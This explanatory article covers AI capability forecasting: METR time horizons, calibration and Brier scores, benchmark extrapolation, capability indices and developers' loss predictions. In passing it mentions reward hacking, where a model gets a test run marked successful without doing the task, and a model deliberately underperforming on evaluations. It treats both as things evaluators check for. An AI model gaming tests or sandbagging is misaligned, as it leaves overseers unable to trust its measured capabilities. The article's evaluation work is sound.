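# Short-horizon AI capability forecasts, safety planning and slower institutional change

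## Capability forecasts, horizons and calibration

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable prediction of what AI systems will be able to do. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Research institutes collect such forecasts from panels of experts, traders bet on them in online markets, and AI companies make them about models they have not finished training. Many have a short horizon, meaning they are checked within about twelve months. Some safety measures now depend on these forecasts, since a company that expects its next model to be dangerous in some respect has to start on the safeguards before the model exists. AI may also bring structural change, meaning lasting change in laws, organisations, markets or working practices. Such change usually takes years, and forecasters who predict next quarter's models well may not predict it well.

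Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* is a typical short-horizon capability forecast. Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events, and traders on this question at one point gave an 86% chance that some AI model would reach a METR time horizon of three hours, at 80% reliability, during 2026. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. The forecast has a quantity, a date, a probability and a source that settles it (METR's published estimate). Without the date or the source, people could disagree about whether it was right. The answer came early, on 8 May 2026, when METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts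 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The weak part of a forecast is often the source used to settle it. METR's tests are a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI models, and benchmarks run out of hard tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so there might be no reliable way to settle a forecast of a 40-hour horizon.

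Loose wording in a forecast does as much damage. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave about a 20% chance that an AI would, within the year, write from scratch a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and formal proof checkers had confirmed the results. Several readers still doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper. The forecaster had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, and eventually called the result ambiguous. The instructions for AI forecasting agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) address this problem first. Agents must identify the exact event, the measurement source and the date before estimating anything, because a forecast of the wrong quantity gets no credit.

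### Point forecasts, distributions and conditional forecasts

A point forecast is a single number. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a version of the METR question in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked how long the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Superforecasters are people selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

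Mythos came within half an hour of those medians before the survey closed. The point forecasts don't show whether this should have surprised the panel, because a forecaster who answers 3.4 hours may think six hours is nearly impossible or quite likely.

On many questions, the institute asks each forecaster for a probability distribution, given as a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The 25th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the experts' median forecast was 18% and their typical 25th percentile was 9%, so a typical expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

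A forecast can also give a probability distribution over dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 17 people estimated when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. At one point their combined median was December 2035, but they put 26.5% of the probability before 2030 and 7.3% after 2070. A planner who saw only the median would have missed how likely the forecasters thought this was to happen this decade.

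A chart of experts' median forecasts shows how much the experts disagree, but not how uncertain each one is. Murphy and colleagues estimated that disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation in the expert forecasts, and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a condition is met, such as what score the best model will reach if developers use ten times as much computing power for training. LEAP's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has this form. The survey defined AGI, roughly, as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast for the year is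 2050. Together, the two answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than 50%.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue for more conditional forecasts because a flat 20% chance of some event gives an official little help in judging whether a given policy would change it. That is fair, but a conditional probability doesn't measure the effect of an action. Computing power might grow tenfold because investors have already seen the models improving, and a government that paid for the same growth when progress was weaker could get much less for it. Nobody can score a conditional forecast, either, if its condition is never met.

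### Capability, use, effect and institutional response

People who talk about "AI progress" often conflate what a model can do, how widely people use it, what effects follow, and how institutions respond. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and societal transformation, and point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Institutional response is also worth treating separately, because institutions can hold back use and can react to a capability that hardly anyone uses yet.

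Driverless taxis show the difference between capability, use, effects and institutional response. The cars can drive themselves within set conditions with nobody at the wheel, but they provided an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. Effects would show up in crash figures and drivers' earnings. The institutional response is up to regulators, who can admit the cars quickly or slowly and can stop them after a bad accident.

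Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, explained his forecast for the use of self-driving cars in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He expected their share of trips to double every year from 0.27% in 2024, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland guessed that the disagreement had little to do with how well the cars will drive, and that his forecast was lower because he gave more weight to regulation and physical barriers, which make adoption slower than gains in capability.

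Some questions that look like forecasts of AI capability are partly forecasts of how quickly an institution will recognise a result. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had recognised the solution. The institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Mayland took these requirements into account when answering the same question, and gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

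On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's result that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news and described the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". A formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven prize problems, followed on 20 November. On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the prize rules were written when formal verification was far less developed, but defended the slow evaluation. Under the two-year rule, the institute cannot recognise the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028.

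So a low number for 2027 was a sound forecast of what the Clay Institute would do, but it was not a forecast about AI. Many panellists who gave low numbers cited the two-year rule. Others thought current AI was incapable of creative mathematics. Panellists in both groups could give the same percentage and get the same score, although the events of 2026 supported the first group's reason and refuted the second's.

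*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) traces experts' disagreement about future economic outcomes mainly to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less to beliefs about how fast AI will improve. Even perfect capability forecasts would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

### Calibration and the Brier score

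Forecasts are calibrated when the predicted events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them should happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who knows that half the questions in a set will resolve "yes" can answer 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't.

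The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over many events, and lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is complete confidence in the wrong answer, and a constant 50% earns 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for both outcomes, so its values are twice as large.)

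Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10%, another gives it 40%, and it happens. They score (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and the second looks far better. But once an event has happened, whoever named the higher number always has the better score, and a crank who gives 99% to everything would have beaten them both. The first forecaster may even have been exactly right, because events with a true chance of 10% do happen one time in ten. Let the two give the same answers to ten similar events, of which one occurs, and the order reverses:

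| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average over ten events, one of which happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The score is useful because it gives forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Exaggerating worsens the expected score, as does moving towards 50% to be safe.

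Judging a forecaster takes more forecasts than most people publish. The ten predictions on Planned Obsolescence covered five easier tasks, at about 80% each, and five harder ones, at about 20% each. Suppose four of the five easier predictions come true by the end of 2026. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get exactly that result 41% of the time, while an overconfident one, whose "80%" events happen only 60% of the time, would get it 26% of the time. The result would therefore be only weak evidence that the forecaster was well calibrated rather than overconfident.

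Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the events as independent. One unexpectedly strong generation of models can make both a video-game milestone and a mathematics milestone arrive early, so ten AI forecasts for the same year may provide little more information than two or three independent ones. When the writer reviewed the list in August, milestones across the categories seemed to be arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, which looks more like a single error about the pace of progress than several separate errors.

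### Why months for models and years for institutions

Planners care about forecasts a few months ahead because developers release new models every few months or more often. Sarma and colleagues count four companies that released major new models within 25 days in November and December 2025, each briefly taking top positions on benchmarks. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. The International AI Safety Report, which is published annually, issued two interim updates in late 2025 because capabilities were changing too quickly for a yearly schedule. Safeguards take longer to develop than the gap between releases. Engineers may need months to build and test a misuse filter or tighten the security around a model, so the lead time from a forecast matters a good deal.

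Structural change takes longer. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the one Millennium Prize solution it has so far accepted. Software use can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. However, a user count does not show whether firms have reorganised their work, and even the amount of use is hard to measure. When the LEAP panel forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist, it was given a starting value of 2%. A later version of the paper behind that value put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%.

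People can also learn sooner whose forecasts to trust when the horizons are short. A person who answers ten questions a month, each with a deadline a few months away, will have well over a hundred scored forecasts within two years. The panel's forecasts for 2040 cannot be scored until that year, unless events settle some of them sooner.

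## Extrapolating measured trends in capability

The most direct way to forecast AI capability is to put past models on one scale, fit a line to their results over time and extend the line. The arithmetic is easy, and most disputes are about the scale. AI ability has no natural unit, so researchers have to construct one. METR uses the time people take to complete tasks, while other groups combine many benchmarks into a single score.

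### From timed tasks to a METR time horizon

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to complete tasks as quickly as they can with the same instructions and tools that the AI models will have. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. The current suite has 228 tasks, such as looking up a fact, writing a function and training a classifier, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data.

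Each AI model then attempts the tasks inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and use tools. METR launches six runs of every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a run marked as a success without doing the task.

METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

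log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when *p* is 50% and positive above that. A stronger model has a higher *α*. The slope *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

The 50% METR time horizon is the task length at which the right side equals zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*. At 80% the log-odds are about 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (*α* − 1.39)/*β*. With *β* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. METR's estimates for the Mythos preview, 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% and at least 16 hours at 50%, have roughly this ratio.

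The 80% figure comes from the fitted curve, not a separate measurement, and depends heavily on the curve's slope. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten that slope considerably. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% figures by up to 35% and raised their 80% figures by up to 100%. Forecasting an 80% METR time horizon therefore partly means predicting which curve METR will use.

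The METR time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a 50% figure doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR tested it on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

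### Doubling times and what they imply

To find the trend, METR regresses the logarithm of leading models' time horizons on their release dates. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to estimate the time horizons themselves, so the exponential shape comes from the data and is not built into the method.

METR's first analysis, published in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, largely because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, and it is shorter still for models released since 2024.

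Some of that change came from the tasks rather than the models. With the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured with both suites and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. That alone would shorten a 165-day doubling time to about 137 days, most of the way to the revised figure.

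In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and gives the doubling time on METR's earlier plot as four months.

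The difference between seven months and four matters even for short-horizon forecasts. If a model has a METR time horizon of *H*₀ today and the doubling time is *d* months, the best model after *m* months should have

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

Suppose *H*₀ is four hours:

| | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon after 12 months | about 13 hours | 32 hours |
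| Time until it reaches a 40-hour week | about 23 months | about 13 months |

An error in the starting value does limited harm because it shifts every later milestone by the same amount. If the true figure today is two hours instead of four, each milestone arrives one doubling time late, which is seven months on the slow trend and four on the fast one. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast. Three months ahead, the two trends give 5.4 and 6.7 hours, which METR could hardly tell apart. After two years, they give 43 and 256 hours.

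Ajeya Cotra made a forecast of this kind on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a METR time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Progress might recently have sped up, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called these numbers much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By then, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

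Even if the time horizon had doubled every four months, it would have grown from five hours to just under eight in that time. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66, so the model could have been exactly on trend. The later figure for Mythos is better evidence that the forecast was too low, since METR's central estimate passed Cotra's 20th percentile with more than seven months of the year left.

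### Scores with a ceiling

METR chose human time as its measure partly because it has no upper limit. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which can't go above 100, so a straight line fitted to percentages will eventually predict an impossible score.

Scores on such a benchmark usually follow an S-curve. Weak models solve only the few easiest tasks, so early gains in ability barely move the score. The score rises fastest when models reach the difficulty level of most of the tasks. Near the top, only the hardest tasks and any broken ones remain, so the score flattens even if models are improving as fast as before.

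Using log-odds removes much of this distortion. Going from 10% to 20% raises the log-odds by 0.81, and going from 2% to 4% raises them by 0.71, so on this scale the two-point rise is nearly as large as the ten-point one. The table shows the effect of a 0.81 increase from different starting points.

| Score before | Score after the same step |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 95% |

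Someone planning defences against a dangerous capability should pay attention when a score rises from 2% to 4%. If the score keeps rising at a steady pace on the log-odds scale, four more steps of the same size would take it above 40%. However, very low scores are noisy. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, a rise from 2% to 4% means solving one more task.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only while models score somewhere in the middle of its range, a period that may now last a year or less. To follow progress for longer, researchers have to link several benchmarks. They can do this with item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers, by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together.

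In the simplest version, the log-odds that a model solves a task equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Suppose model A scores 50% on one benchmark and 12% on a harder one. Its log-odds are 0 on the first and about −2 on the second, so the second benchmark is about two units harder. If model B has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50%, it is about two units more able than A, so its predicted score on the easier one is about 88%. With enough overlap between models and benchmarks, a computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties at once. Many versions also give each benchmark its own slope, because some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do.

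A capabilities index is a set of ability scores that researchers have estimated in this way from many benchmarks. The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. Anthropic has an internal version for its own models. Only differences in ability affect the predicted scores, so the makers of an index have to set its zero and units by convention. Epoch AI did this by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

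The scale has no ceiling, so forecasters can extend a trend in the index well past the point where any one benchmark is exhausted. But to learn what a model with a score of 160 will be able to do, a forecaster has to convert the score back into a predicted result on a particular benchmark. A single ability score also hides uneven progress. If developers concentrate on coding, and half the benchmarks test coding, the index will rise quickly even when the models' other skills have hardly changed. Costa points out that the estimates can also be unstable when there are few models or when many of them are closely related.

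### A forecast from 2025 and what happened

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways of making such predictions in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). Two predict a benchmark score directly, one from the computing power used to train a model and the other from its release date. The other four use one of these inputs to predict an intermediate measure of general ability, then convert that measure into a benchmark score with an S-curve. The intermediate measure is either the model's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between the answers of two anonymous models, or the first principal component of its benchmark results. This is the single weighted combination of results that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, and it works as a simple capabilities index.

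The researchers ran a backtest on 38 models from a public leaderboard, fitting each method to older models and checking its predictions against newer ones. For their real forecasts, they used release date to predict Elo rating, and Elo rating to predict benchmark score. This method doesn't require a figure for training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, which many developers keep secret. The backtest was a fairly easy test of the methods because it used question-and-answer benchmarks, while the real forecasts were about agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps.

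One forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The researchers expected that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of them, and general-purpose agents with little customisation would solve 54%. They warned that both numbers might be too low because the method did not account for models that use more computing power to think before answering.

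The best agents fell short of the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81%. With a minimal scaffold that offered little more than a command line, the same model solved about 74%, above the 54% forecast for simple agents. In log-odds, the forecast error for simple agents was about twice as large as the error for the best agents.

One forecast was too high and the other too low, so the researchers did not consistently overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress. They expected a gap of 33 percentage points between simple and highly tuned agents, but the actual gap was about seven. This is probably because developers trained the models to plan and check their own work, which earlier agents had needed elaborate scaffolds to do. The extrapolation depended on scaffolds mattering as much in 2026 as they had in 2024. The headline forecast was still good for one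 made eleven months ahead, but results on the benchmark were already close to the maximum score, where large differences in ability produce small differences in score.

### Errors in the scale and errors in the slope

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian questioned this assumption. They re-estimated the METR time horizons of 26 models, replacing the straight-line relationship between difficulty and doublings of human time with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

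The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for an AI. Raising a METR time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, the two statisticians repeatedly held out a fifth of the task families, predicted the results on them, and scored the predictions with the Brier score and other proper scoring rules. Their estimates beat the standard method on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from models with METR time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era.

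This weakens claims about how fast models improved in 2023 and 2024 more than forecasts that start from today's models, because the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They found that METR's published figures, once rescaled, match the ability scores in their own statistical model almost perfectly. In practice, METR's chart may be close to a general capabilities index expressed in hours.

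The more serious problem for forecasters is that METR's earlier suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the 40-hour week in the worked example above is already outside the measured range. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate. If a 100-hour task is hardly harder for an AI than a 30-hour one, METR time horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement. If longer tasks demand some skill that current models lack, time horizons could stall for a while.

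The time humans take to complete each task is also uncertain. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, ignores failed attempts, and sometimes averages only a few successful ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Counting failed attempts raised METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

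The doubling time is so much steadier because an error that multiplies every METR time horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raised and the public data cannot rule out. If so, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true doubling time is even shorter than METR's estimate.

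### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to the METR time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

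That comparison gives the S-curve an unfair advantage. The S-curve has three parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also fitted it directly to the raw METR time horizons, whereas METR fitted its line to their logarithms. On the raw scale, an error of a few minutes on the longest time horizon counts for more than a 50% error on an early model's. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the fits are not directly comparable, and say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

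Their curve implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours, because an S-curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, and the leading models at that point, around June 2025, had METR time horizons of roughly 100 minutes. METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, with a very wide interval. By May 2026 even the bottom of the interval for Mythos was 8.5 hours, so progress did not level off at the ceiling the curve implied.

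Ge and colleagues' explanation for a future plateau has held up better than the curve. They treat AI ability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. They argue that growth from larger models and more data slowed just as developers began training models to reason step by step, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The product can look exponential while new technologies keep arriving, but it levels off once they stop.

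The researchers prove this for a simplified version in which all the technologies are equally steep and evenly spaced. In that version, the growth rate declines steadily from the first inflection point to the last, whereas METR's data show it rising since 2023. The fuller version has enough free parameters to fit a speed-up, and it put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November update still found exponential growth in some capabilities, which is early evidence against an imminent plateau but covers only a few months.

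In response to proposals for S-curves, METR argues that the data show no sign of slowing growth and that, when only the left side of the curve is visible, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimated ceilings. The second point is right, but it also means the data cannot rule out a ceiling a few doublings away. This uncertainty hardly matters for a forecast of three or six months, since even a symmetrical S-curve takes several doublings to bend visibly away from an exponential, but it matters a great deal for forecasts that extend the line to 2030.

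### Few measurements, mostly from one source

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones but audited the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa chose these systems for the audit and does not present them as a complete list. Only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a 50% METR time horizon. Developers had released the weights of 35 systems, none of which METR had measured. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026.

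Forecasters often treat computing power as the cause of progress and want to estimate how much capability changes when computing power doubles. Seven systems are too few for that estimate, particularly as they cluster in time and don't represent developers evenly. Developers know how much computing power they used and can base predictions on their own training runs. Outsiders mostly have to use release dates, which work well only as long as everything that drives progress continues at its usual pace.

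The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in its record came from METR's programme. These results share the same tasks, timings and curve-fitting choices, so they aren't 52 independent confirmations of a trend. By a standard measure of concentration, the record was less diverse than if it had drawn equally on two sources. Costa doesn't blame METR for this and credits its unusually open documentation. The remedy is for other organisations to measure the same models over time with different tasks, which would show how much of METR's trend depends on its methods.

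A forecaster can at least name the version of the suite that will settle a prediction. A forecast of "a 10-hour METR time horizon by June" means different things under the 170-task and 228-task versions, and the difference can be as large as several months of progress.

### Test suites too short for the newest models

Fitting a logistic curve to find the task length at which a model's probability of success crosses 50% requires both successes and failures. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, that length moves beyond the longest tasks, and chance results on the few remaining hard ones determine the estimate. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

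METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, as reported in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is nearly a year of progress at the 131-day doubling time. The uncertainty in Mythos's measured time horizon is therefore almost as large as the growth that a twelve-month extrapolation from it would predict.

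The interval matters less for comparisons between models. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and since every model faces the same tasks, an unlucky selection affects them all similarly. We can reasonably be confident that Mythos was well ahead of Opus 4.5 while having little idea of Mythos's absolute METR time horizon. The lower bound is more trustworthy than the upper one because it depends on tasks that the model completed.

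Adding longer tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR went from 14 tasks of eight hours or more to 31, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to time. To time four people on a month-long task, METR would have to pay for four months of skilled work, and some of those people would fail the task. Test designers also have to keep adding longer tasks as models improve. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the longest task in the suite has to become eight times longer every year.

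In its November update, METR tested models on tasks whose difficulty depends on judgement as well as length. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, so a trend measured on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to capability on other tasks.

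### Test tasks and ordinary work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. Naam converts the leading ECI score on 1 September 2026 into a METR time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

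Part of that gap comes from the conversion, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. The 80% figure METR measured for Mythos, 3 hours 6 minutes, is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The internal tasks may explain some of the rest. Critics have replied to Naam that some of them may be impossible for anyone, and a modest share of impossible tasks would keep any model below 80%. METR has also long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and they suit a newly hired contractor better than an employee who knows the project. In METR's follow-up research, models performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

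A constant gap would not affect forecasts of growth. If real work were always 15 times harder than the tests, the two trends would have the same doubling time. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, based on OpenAI's internal figure, which grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, and the mix of work that staff give to AI probably changes as the models improve. People tend to give a better model harder problems, which would hold down its measured success even as it became more useful.

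## How AI companies predict a model before it is finished

Outsiders who forecast by extending public trends can use only what developers release or publish. A developer also knows how much computing power it plans to use for its next model and how smaller models trained with the same methods performed. During training it can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and some of its finished models may be unreleased.

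Outsiders can badly misjudge the models that AI companies are building. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people often overestimate the computing power behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along with new Anthropic charts that showed three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest that Anthropic had released, so anyone extrapolating from the released Claude models that week lacked the highest score. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public a little more information, including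 how the company allocates its computing power.

Developers use their private information to decide which models need close testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, they look at the planned computing power and any improvements in method before a training run, then track a few measurements that need few resources during it. Having a forecast lets them notice when a result is unexpectedly high or low. A high result is a reason to test early for dangerous capabilities. A low one can also call for investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

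### Predicting loss from small training runs

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Researchers average this loss over a large sample of text the model hasn't seen. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss, so these two models have perplexities of 4 and 2.

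Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, or compute. The usual formula is

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is training compute and *b* is negative. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. To forecast a large run, the developer trains several small models, finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that fit their losses best, and puts the large run's compute into the formula.

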